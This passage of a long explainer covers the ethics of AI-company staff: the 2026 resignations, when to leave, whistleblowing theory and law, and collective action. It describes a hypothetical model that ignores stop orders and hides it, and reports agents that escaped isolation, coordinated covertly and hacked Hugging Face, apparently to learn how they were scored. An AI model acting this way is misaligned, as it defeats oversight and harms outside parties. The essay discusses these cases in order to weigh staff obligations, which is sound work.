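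In the same discussion, a critic argued that AI companies are worse than the tobacco industry, because tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and superintelligence could kill 8 billion. The employee answered that it makes no sense to judge people by a calculation whose premises they don't believe. That defence is fair for someone who has thought about the danger and honestly rejects it, but weak for someone who has avoided thinking about it. Another participant argued that people who cause harm through an honest mistake still owe compensation, as the borrowers did for the damaged car in David Miller's example. Compensation would be impossible after human extinction, because nobody would be left to receive it.

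### The departures of 2026

Several well-known researchers left frontier developers in 2026, and reporters tended to describe them as one movement. Their stated reasons were quite different.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February with a letter to colleagues. He warned that "the world is in peril", though PC Gamer also quotes him saying that this was "not just from AI" but from many connected crises. He came closest to criticising the company when he said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving, so his letter is poor evidence for or against Anthropic.

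Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week in an essay for *The New York Times*. She had "deep reservations" about the company's advertising plans and about how ChatGPT might manipulate its users. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after it signed a Pentagon contract that permitted "killer drones", according to a commentary on NDTV, not Turner himself. Both seem to have objected to particular decisions that their companies could have reversed. A researcher with the same objection might reasonably move to a competitor that had decided otherwise.

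Jacob Coxon worked on the early stages of training models for about three years, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. When he resigned on 8 September, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", so moving from one to the other would not have solved his problem. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports him saying that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understood it well but felt that they had to build superintelligence first.

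Coxon, who knew the pressures at Anthropic first-hand, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. But he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought colleagues were sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pressing on.

He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of promoting the company. But he kept his OpenAI equity. In November he called it "blood money" before a Stanford audience and explained that he liked money. People mocked him, and a few days later he promised to give the equity's full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

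David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, left the company around the end of September and blamed its culture. OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, Robinson argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to learn from safety experts in other fields. He also wanted new science to ensure that much more capable systems will behave well when nobody is watching, before anyone builds them.

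Robinson also explained why he hadn't stayed. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that he could have argued from inside for major changes to staff and culture, but he and his colleagues were always too busy with the next model. He concluded that some of the pressure had to come from outside. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

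Robinson's reason should worry people who plan to join a company and reform it. He had a senior safety job and more than three years at the company, but he ran out of time. Someone with less standing would probably find reform even harder.

### Staying and speaking

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon the next day. "Jacob is correct," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also quotes him as saying Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, posted a similar warning in a personal capacity.

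Hubinger has worked on AI safety for years, including at MIRI. When he moved to Anthropic, he said that current models were getting quite scary and that he wanted to be closer to the action. He also said that joining did not mean he endorsed everything the company did. He has since called Anthropic "very good", adding that readers should take into account that he works there (Hubinger, on the Effective Altruism Forum).

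Hubinger's reply scandalized some people, and in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport found it more shocking than the resignation. But Hubinger's position is consistent. If companies will keep building these systems whether or not he resigns, and nobody yet knows how to make them safe, somebody has to look for a way, and he may do that more effectively from inside. Coxon also accepts the danger but disagrees with him about whether staying can reduce it.

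Hubinger's post also showed that at least one senior employee could publicly contradict his company's reassuring image and, so far, keep his job. Far more people heard the warning because Coxon had left. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. Someone planning to resign can't count on this much attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that others had said much the same before and attracted far less.

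### How to tell whether insiders change decisions

The best evidence of an employee's influence would be a decision that managers changed because of what she found, at some loss to the company. Such decisions are easy to overcount. Suppose an evaluator makes 20 recommendations in a year and her managers adopt 14, but they had already planned to do 12 of those. She changed their minds on only two of the eight they opposed. If neither change delayed a launch or lost a customer, she still doesn't know what managers would do when safety required such a loss.

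She could collect this evidence herself by writing down, before each release meeting, what the managers intend to do and what she will recommend, then comparing her notes with what they did. The notes would also keep her from remembering only the arguments she won. An applicant has no such notes, but can at least ask staff whether a failed test has ever stopped a release.

Comparing companies is a weak way to tell whether safety researchers improve their employers' behaviour. If a company with many safety researchers behaves better than one with few, the researchers may have improved it, or they may have joined because it was already better. There would be stronger evidence of their influence if a company's behaviour clearly worsened after its safety staff left, provided that nothing else changed at the same time, such as the competition it faced.

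The public record for 2026 is mixed on whether worried employees influence these companies. Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Nolan says this was partly a response to growing concern, including a letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers. But the break-ins were public and embarrassing, so the companies might have paused without any pressure from staff. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model. In February, Anthropic had abandoned a commitment in its safety policy to act alone. Anthropic probably employs more people who fear AI than any of its rivals, but they either could not prevent this or did not want to, since some may have thought the old commitment was unwise.

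Promises are weaker evidence than any of this. OpenAI's head of policy now says that safety should take priority when it conflicts with speed, but this would mean more if the company had already chosen safety over speed when doing so was expensive.

### When to leave

Carlsmith says he would have a strong reason to leave if the job stopped him from writing publicly as much as he wants to, but he thinks he is more likely to leave because he could do better work elsewhere. He also thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He doesn't say what would show that the time had come.

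Karnofsky has said that if he were running an AI company, and it had a model that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would want no part in building it further. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether stopping would persuade governments and other companies to act or would just make them laugh. An employee who agrees could treat a company's refusal to stop despite clear signs as a reason to resign.

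The employee who gave 25% can use his own estimates to work out when to leave. If he thinks the harm would be twice the good, the job is worthwhile only while the chance that it is a mistake stays below one in three. His 25% is already close to that, so he should leave after fairly modest bad news.

One critic of Anthropic asks its staff to state in advance what evidence would make them quit. This is good advice even for those who reject the rest of the criticism. A researcher could write down her conditions before her first day and give them to a friend outside the company, who won't be under the same pressure to reinterpret them. The list might include the company dropping a safety commitment she had relied on, or two years passing without her changing any important decision.

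The people who left would set a lower threshold for quitting. Robinson's reasoning suggests quitting once the work leaves no time to change anything fundamental and outside pressure looks more promising. Coxon urged other staff to rethink their work, and he now says only political action will slow the companies down. He wants Anthropic to refuse to build models that can develop their own successors, so he would presumably advise anyone working towards such models to leave now. Someone who thinks, as George does, that nobody should do the work at all has a reason to refuse it, however useful their presence might be.

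Both sides should agree that an engineer who makes models more powerful, has never changed a company decision and could do useful safety work elsewhere has no good reason to stay, apart from the salary. Carlsmith plans to keep his spending and financial commitments low enough that he could leave comfortably even if his equity became worthless. Anyone who joins with conditions for leaving should do the same, or they may find reasons to think the conditions haven't been met.

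## When must an employee speak up?

An employee of a frontier developer may learn things that nobody outside the company knows, and she will still know them if she resigns. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a new model stops working on a task when its operators tell it to. In 6 of 200 runs, the model keeps working and hides this from them. She reports the failures, which company policy requires to go to the committee that decides on releases. A week later she sees the committee's papers, and her report isn't among them. The summary lists no failures, the committee has approved the release, and the model goes on sale in three weeks.

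She could raise the problem inside the company. She could also tell the public how dangerous she thinks this kind of AI is, without mentioning the test, or disclose confidential information, such as the report itself, to a regulator or a journalist. Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone able to act on it, outside the normal chain of command. This includes leaking the report, and perhaps also complaining over her manager's head. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), going to the public through the media raises the most ethical questions.

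She should clearly raise the matter inside the company. Telling the company about failed tests is her job, and she can ask the committee's chair in one email whether he has seen the report. The omission may also be an accident, which the email would probably correct. It is harder to decide what she should do if the chair tells her to drop the matter.

### Preventing harm or avoiding complicity

The American philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known answer. He worked it out partly from the Ford Pinto, a car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. De George thinks employees may blow the whistle when three conditions hold:

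1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. They have reported the threat to their immediate superior and made their moral concern clear.
3. If the superior did nothing effective, they have tried everything else inside the company, going up to the board if necessary.

They have a duty to do so only if two more conditions hold:

4. They have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and that the danger is serious and likely.
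5. They have good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to themselves.

This is a demanding test, and De George thought that the Pinto's engineers had no duty to go public.

Michael Davis, in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, objects that this standard theory seems to have too many exceptions among real cases. Whistleblowers often lose their careers, which is far more than a bystander normally has to give up to help a stranger. Some expose wrongs that injure nobody, and whistleblowers rarely prevent the harm. In January 1986 the engineer Roger Boisjoly argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger because its rubber seals might fail in the cold. His managers overruled him, and seven people died. He then told a presidential commission what had happened, too late to save the crew, but Davis still counts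 his testimony as whistleblowing.

Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. An employee must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily, and if she believes that the organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true. She does not have to expect success. Defenders of De George reply that Davis misread him and some of the cases, including Challenger.

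### A danger without a track record

De George's first condition is hard for the evaluator to apply because she doesn't know whether the model will harm anyone. Suppose customers give it a million tasks a day and tell it to stop in 1% of them. If it disobeys as often as it did in her test, it will ignore 300 orders a day. Nearly all of these might concern spreadsheets, but one might concern a power station. Her test may have been much harsher than ordinary use, in which case the figure would be lower. Ford's engineers could crash cars and count the fires, but nobody has a record of accidents caused by models that hide what they are doing.

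The fourth and fifth conditions have the same problem. An impartial observer might read her report and reasonably conclude that the danger was real but unlikely. She also can't say whether publicity would stop the release. Even satisfying the third condition may take too long, because a board that meets every two months may not meet before the model goes on sale.

Under a strict reading of De George's conditions, nobody could blow the whistle on an unprecedented danger until it had hurt somebody. But if the conditions required only that a product "might" do serious harm, rather than that it "will", almost any pessimistic engineer could go public about almost any powerful model. A better approach is to make the evidence an employee needs depend on whom she tells. A regulator can check a confidential report and drop it if she is wrong, so a reasonable suspicion should be enough. A newspaper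 story may ruin the reputation of the person she accuses even if he has a good explanation, so she needs much better evidence to go to a journalist.

Davis's theory fits her case better. She has to prove only that someone kept a failed test from the people who had to decide, not that the model is dangerous, and she has the documents to do it. Her work also contributes to the wrong, because customers will trust the model partly on the grounds that the company's evaluators tested it. If the chair refuses to correct the summary, she seems to have a duty to tell someone outside. But her belief has to be true, and the committee may have discussed her results at a meeting she didn't attend, so she has good reason to ask before she accuses anyone.

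Suppose instead that the committee read her report, discussed it properly and released the model anyway, so that nobody concealed anything from the people in charge. On Davis's theory, she would have to show that the release itself was seriously wrong, and informed colleagues may honestly disagree with her. Her case for disclosing documents is much weaker, but she is as free as before to say in public that companies are taking too much risk.

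Davis's theory also has a gap. Under it, an operations manager who finds the missing report while moving files may have no duty to reveal it, because he has contributed little or nothing to the wrong, although he could tell a regulator as easily as she could. More plausibly, each theory is right about part of the duty. People should avoid contributing to wrongs and should also prevent serious harm when the burden on them is reasonable.

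### What the profession's code requires

The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, revised in 2018, gives more definite guidance on small signs of danger than either theory. It requires computing professionals to report any signs of risks in a system that might result in harm. If leaders do nothing to reduce the risks, whistleblowing may be necessary, but professionals should first assess the situation carefully because misguided reports can also do harm. The code also says that no one should deploy a system whose future risks can't be reliably predicted unless it is frequently reassessed. This rule suits AI models much better than De George's first condition.

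The code also requires members to keep confidential information private unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself. Even then, they should disclose it only to appropriate authorities. The missing report is probably evidence of a broken company rule, so under the code the evaluator could take it to a regulator but not to a newspaper.

The code may have little influence on people's decisions. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 scenarios about ethical decisions in software work, and told some of them to consider the code. The answers of those told to consider it did not differ noticeably from the answers of those who hadn't seen it. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022) cites this as evidence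 that a code alone is not enough to affect practitioners. The result is fair evidence against expecting a document to change people's judgment, but the experiment did not test whether the code helps someone who has already decided to object and wants something to cite to her manager.

### Secrets that are worth keeping

A promise of confidentiality can protect other people as well as profits. The evaluator's files may contain customers' private messages. Her colleagues may have spoken frankly because they trusted everyone in the room. If staff start to expect leaks, managers will show test results to fewer people and researchers will put less in writing, so the next evaluator may never see the committee's papers.

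Loyalty to the company is a weaker reason for silence. The philosopher Ronald Duska argued that companies are not proper objects of loyalty, because they exist to make money and loyalty depends on mutual sacrifice, which their relations with staff don't involve. Many AI staff would disagree, since they joined for a mission rather than a salary. But if the mission is to make AI safe, a company can hardly call an evaluator disloyal for insisting that its own committee read a safety report. The philosopher Sissela Bok pointed out that whistleblowers accuse particular people of wrongdoing, so fairness requires the evaluator to check her facts and leave out colleagues who had no part in the omission.

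Some secrets are dangerous in themselves. If the test had been about biological weapons, the report might contain the exact questions that made the model explain how to build one. The unilateralist's curse is a strong reason for the evaluator not to release such a report on her own. She can usually expose the wrongdoing without spreading dangerous information, by revealing that the model failed a test and that the summary left this out, and giving the details only to an authority that needs them to check her claim.

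### Speaking bluntly about the risk

An employee can state her honest view of the danger without revealing secrets. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, thinks far more people should do this. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that people who believe AI could kill everyone should say so plainly and often, even if they work in policy. He thinks listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and treat it as shameful.

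Soares describes encouraging his fellow guests at a dinner with an elected official to speak their minds. The boldest warning any of them gave was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping people out, perhaps starting within three years. If this is typical, people who soften their warnings to politicians may be describing smaller risks than the ones those politicians already worry about.

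Soares's main evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Before publication they asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This surprised Soares. His count is a better sample than a list of favourable quotations because it includes the people who didn't endorse the book. But most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it in public.

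Soares and a friend drew opposite conclusions from SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought the drafters should have talked openly about extinction and asked for much stronger rules, because asking for little more than annual safety reports made the threat hard to believe. He admits that the veto fits both explanations, so it supports neither. The friend was impressed by the endorsements but still isn't sure that a bolder bill would have done better, because what worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

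A retired general also risks much less by endorsing a book than a senator does by supporting a strict law. ControlAI's experience with the word "extinction" somewhat supports Soares, at least when there is time for a long briefing. But blunt warnings don't persuade everyone. In September 2026, a few days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning, President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports.

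Another objection is that advice to be brave may make people sound surer than they are. A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* distinguishes speakers who leave listeners free to disagree from those who press them with phrases like "we can all agree". Soares says he uses "cowardice" to describe what people leave out, not their tone, and he accepts that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash. So an evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe should say 10% rather than adopt Soares's confidence.

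Soares mostly argues that bluntness works, which gives people a reason to speak rather than a duty. Honesty supports a narrower duty. The evaluator needn't publish her opinions, but if a legislator asks what worries her, she shouldn't mention only spam and copyright when she is seriously worried about extinction. The duty is stronger if her silence would mislead people, for instance because her employer has sent her to reassure them.

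### From the Right to Warn letter to the law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to promise OpenAI that he would never criticise it, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

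The letter's signatories asked companies for four commitments. Companies should not stop staff from criticising them over risks, and should set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They should let staff voice concerns in public as long as trade secrets stay protected. Finally, they should not punish anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The signatories therefore treated disclosing confidential information as a last resort, much as De George does.

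Legislators have since turned some of these requests into law or proposed to.

| | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
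| The EU's whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Current, former and prospective workers, contractors, trainees, volunteers, shareholders and managers | Breaches of the AI Act, including reasonable suspicions of likely ones | The company's own channel or a public authority, and the public under certain conditions |
| The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses that could let someone acquire advanced AI, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | A regulator, the attorney general, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague with authority to act |

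Under SB 53 (reproduced in Counsel Stack, 2025), an employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows such a danger or violation. The evaluator is almost certainly covered, because assessing risk is her job. But Counsel Stack's *Whistleblower Protections* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. She would struggle to show that with six bad runs. She might do better to report a violation, because the missing report is easier to prove than the danger, as it is under Davis's theory. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks.

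A training engineer has less protection than a colleague in a safety role. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees are protected when they report violations, but only those in safety roles are protected when they report catastrophic risks that break no law. It also finds it unclear who counts as having a safety role. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* points out that the protections exclude freelancers, outside partners and board members. But its claim that whistleblowers must be in critical safety roles goes too far, since FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* (2026) shows that an older section still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53.

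Lawyers also disagree about what a dismissed employee could win. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that staff may sue for damages, court orders and legal fees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says the law lacks compensatory damages and predicts long and expensive litigation. According to Greenberg Traurig, directors must receive summaries of internal reports every quarter, so a summary may not reach them before the evaluator's model goes on sale in three weeks.

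In Europe, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The directive covers many more people than SB 53, but it protects reports of breaches, not reports of dangers that break no rule. This limit matters less for the most powerful models, because the Act requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and failing to do so is itself a breach. A worker may go straight to an authority. She may go public if the authority hasn't acted within three months (six in complicated cases), or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage. An evaluator employed in California probably couldn't use these protections against her American employer.

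The U.S. Senate's bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, comes closest to what the signatories wanted from the law. It would let an employee report a company's failure to deal with a serious danger even if the company was breaking no law. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and no contract could take the right away. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, but The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still listed it as pending on 5 November.

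California's protection might not last either. A federal package would replace state safety laws for frontier models, including California's, according to the office of one of its sponsors (quoted in Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It is unclear whether the package would also replace the whistleblower rules, which are in the state's Labor Code. Neither SB 53 nor the American bill lists journalists or the public among the people an employee may tell.

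### When the law protects too little

Retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such a case serves as a warning to everyone still at the company, because almost nobody can prove what happened. In July, Senator Grassley asked Meta about a still unproven allegation that it had dismissed two people after they gave information to Congress. His letter, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026), cites a claim that both had excellent performance reviews.

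De George's fifth condition makes the duty depend partly on the risk to the employee, so employees with weaker protection have less of a duty to speak up. Unfortunately, this means a company that punishes whistleblowers harshly enough can release most of its staff from the duty to expose it. But asking people to ruin themselves because their employer is ruthless seems worse. Davis's conditions don't mention harm to the employee, but he can hardly ignore it when an evaluator's right to live in the country depends on her job. She may still have a reason to speak, but also a good excuse for staying silent.

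Weak legal protection excuses some kinds of silence more than others. The lack of a federal law doesn't excuse the evaluator from emailing the chair. If he refuses to act, she should probably tell the attorney general, preferably after talking to her own lawyer, since SB 53 gives her some protection for doing so. Giving the report to a newspaper would expose her to dismissal and a lawsuit, and with evidence as uncertain as hers, it would at most be good but not required. A colleague who has savings and has already left would risk less, so he may bear more of the duty if he knows the same facts.

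Even good remedies can take months. Under the American bill, a dismissed employee could win her job back with double back pay, but she would first have to complain to the Department of Labor, and she could sue only if it had not issued a final decision within 180 days. Someone with three months' savings might have to accept a settlement before then.

Employees also create some of the personal risk of speaking up. Someone who knows about a serious danger and accepts a large payment never to criticise the company resembles the man in Miller's example who handcuffs himself to a tree to avoid having to rescue someone. Speaking up would now cost the employee a fortune, but he agreed to those terms. A junior employee has a better excuse if she signed a standard contract on her first day, before she knew there was anything to report.

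## What can staff without authority achieve together?

If thirty evaluators had asked the committee's chair about the missing report on the same morning, he would have found it much harder to tell them to drop the matter. With a launch three weeks away, he could have fired one evaluator but not thirty, because nobody would have been left to test the model. People who can prevent a harm only as a group may have a duty to form one, but forming a group is worthwhile only if it can get something its members can't get alone.

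### What staff can withhold

In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist argues that the people who build frontier models may be the most powerful workforce in modern history. An AI technologist told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. Such people need years of training, and around early 2025 the most sought-after were paid $5 million or more a year. The investor admits that perhaps no employee could stop a release alone, because leaders control the budgets and others replace those who resign.

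A group of staff is harder to replace than one person. Suppose a company has twenty engineers who know how to run its training system, and it needs fifteen of them. The others can cover for one who resigns, but if six refuse to work on a model, the training stops until the company gives in or finds new people.

Companies also need the people they are trying to hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some candidates praise the practice only to fit in at Anthropic. Amodei is also describing his own company's good influence. Still, an engineer who turns down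 a job can explain why to the recruiter in one email.

Owning shares in their company weakens the power of staff, because a delay they demand may reduce the value of those shares. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its staff can now see how bad news changes the value of their shares. But once they can sell their shares, they can also better afford to resign.

When rival companies are ready to hire them, staff can believably threaten to leave. But this also makes the threat less useful to anyone who wants the whole industry to slow down, because an engineer who resigns and does the same work for a rival has only moved that work to another company.

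The more of the work AI does, the fewer people a company needs. If AI systems let five engineers run the training system instead of fifteen, sixteen of the twenty would have to refuse, rather than six, to stop the work. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This suggests that staff will have less bargaining power later than they have now, though it doesn't mean Anthropic could lose 80% of its engineers, since somebody still has to decide what to build and check the result.

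At Microsoft, a group calling itself Concerned Microsoft Workers wrote to management in autumn 2026 to criticise its "speed-at-all-costs" approach to AI and ask for a say in how the company builds and uses it. On 26 October the company offered voluntary buyouts to around 66,000 staff. Mint's *Microsoft buyouts* reports that the letter was already circulating before the announcement, so neither was simply a reply to the other. But threatening to resign gives staff little leverage when the company is offering to pay tens of thousands of them to leave.

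### Why engineers keep quiet

In *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and three colleagues asked software engineers about their own ethical concerns, rather than principles the researchers had chosen. They surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, across five continents. Some worried about simple bugs, others about military or surveillance work, and a few about whether their industry should exist at all. Even engineers in fairly strong positions often couldn't resolve their concerns. Some couldn't risk losing their income or their right to stay in the country, and others worked for organisations that rewarded other priorities. The researchers concluded that engineers need help building the collective power to fix ethical problems more than they need help noticing them.

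In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into products. They found that companies put product launches first, and that ethics was hard to express in the metrics companies reward. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships these workers relied on. As a result, workers who raised a problem took on much of the risk personally.

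In *Power and Play* (2024), Widder and others had three corporate teams and one activist team play a game designed to start broad discussions of AI ethics. Whether people raised a criticism depended on who held power in the group and what they thought was within the scope of their work. The researchers doubted that such games would directly change any product, but thought the games might help people find allies for later action.

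These studies are small, and their participants were volunteers, mostly from outside frontier developers. The 2023 interviews also took place before AI staff began to speak out in large numbers. Connor Leahy of ControlAI describes another obstacle in The Irish Times, saying that AI workers were long afraid to speak publicly because people might think them alarmist. If he is right, many may have been waiting for somebody else to speak first.

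### Who signs first

Suppose ten researchers at one company all agree with a letter that asks for outside checks on releases. Each is afraid of standing out and will sign only when enough of the others have. Two need one signature before they will sign, and the other eight need two, three, four and so on, up to nine. The letter gets no signatures because nobody is willing to go first.

Suppose one of the two boldest researchers signs anyway. The other sees one signature and adds hers. The researcher who needs two signatures then signs, followed by the one who needs three, and so on until all ten have signed.

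In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how easily such chains break. Suppose the researcher who needed three signatures has just taken out a mortgage and now needs five. The letter gets three signatures and stops, because everyone left needs at least four. Their manager would probably conclude that only three of the ten cared.

An organiser can avoid this by collecting names privately and promising to publish the letter only when enough people have signed. If she promises to wait for six names, the six researchers who need five others or fewer can all sign safely. Once the letter is out, the remaining four join one at a time. A promise to publish at five names would fail, because only four researchers are willing to sign with just four others.

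| With the mortgage-holder needing five others | Final number of signatures |
|---|---|
| Open list, and nobody goes first | 0 |
| Open list, and one of the boldest goes first | 3 |
| Private list, published at five names | 0 |
| Private list, published at six names | 10 |

A letter can be easier to sign when it needs more signatures before it is published. MIRI's pledge to march only if 100,000 people promise to come works the same way. An organiser who doesn't know how many signatures her colleagues would want can ask each of them for a minimum, then publish the largest list that meets the minimum of everyone on it. Her colleagues have to trust her to keep the names private until then, because a leaked draft would expose the few who signed early.

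### Three earlier letters

The physicist Leo Szilard helped start the American atomic bomb project, and in July 1945 he tried to limit the bomb's use. In 2018 Google staff protested against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff demanded Sam Altman's return just after the board dismissed him.

| | Demand | Signatures | Response | Lasting effect |
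|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard, 1945 | No atomic bombing of Japan unless it had refused surrender terms published in detail | 70, at the project's Chicago laboratory | The army held the petition back, and President Truman almost certainly never saw it | None on the bombing, though atomic scientists later campaigned successfully for civilian control of atomic energy |
| Google, 2018 | Cancel Maven and never build technology for war | More than 4,000, of about 85,000 staff | Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons | Other companies took over the work, and Google dropped the promise in 2025 |
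| OpenAI, 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | More than 700, of about 770 staff | Altman returned within five days | Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board |

The people who signed Szilard's petition had almost no work left to withhold, because the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its part of the bomb project and other people were assembling the bomb at Los Alamos. Szilard had also softened the petition. The first version, which nearly 60 people signed, asked the president to rule out using atomic bombs in that phase of the war. The weaker version got a few more signatures but had no more influence.

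Google's staff won with about 5% of the workforce, partly because Maven brought in very little money compared with advertising. About a dozen people resigned over the project, and Google had to consider how many more might follow or refuse to join. But Google's promise lasted less than seven years, and staff had no way to enforce it once the protest was over.

OpenAI's staff had the most power of the three groups. Nearly all of them threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire them, so the board risked being left with almost no employees. The staff also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered an upcoming sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The board had said only that Altman was not consistently candid with it, so the staff were not exactly opposing caution. But they forced out directors whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of its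 investors, and most of them can't have known the directors' full reasons. Staff who can do this for a chief executive won't necessarily use their power to make AI safer.

### From the Hugging Face attack to the September essay

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

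Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. But nine employees told The New York Times (in an article republished by The Irish Times) that researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and that many agreed companies were building AI too fast.

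On 28 July, staff of several frontier AI developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the world to be able to slow down later, but did not call for a pause.

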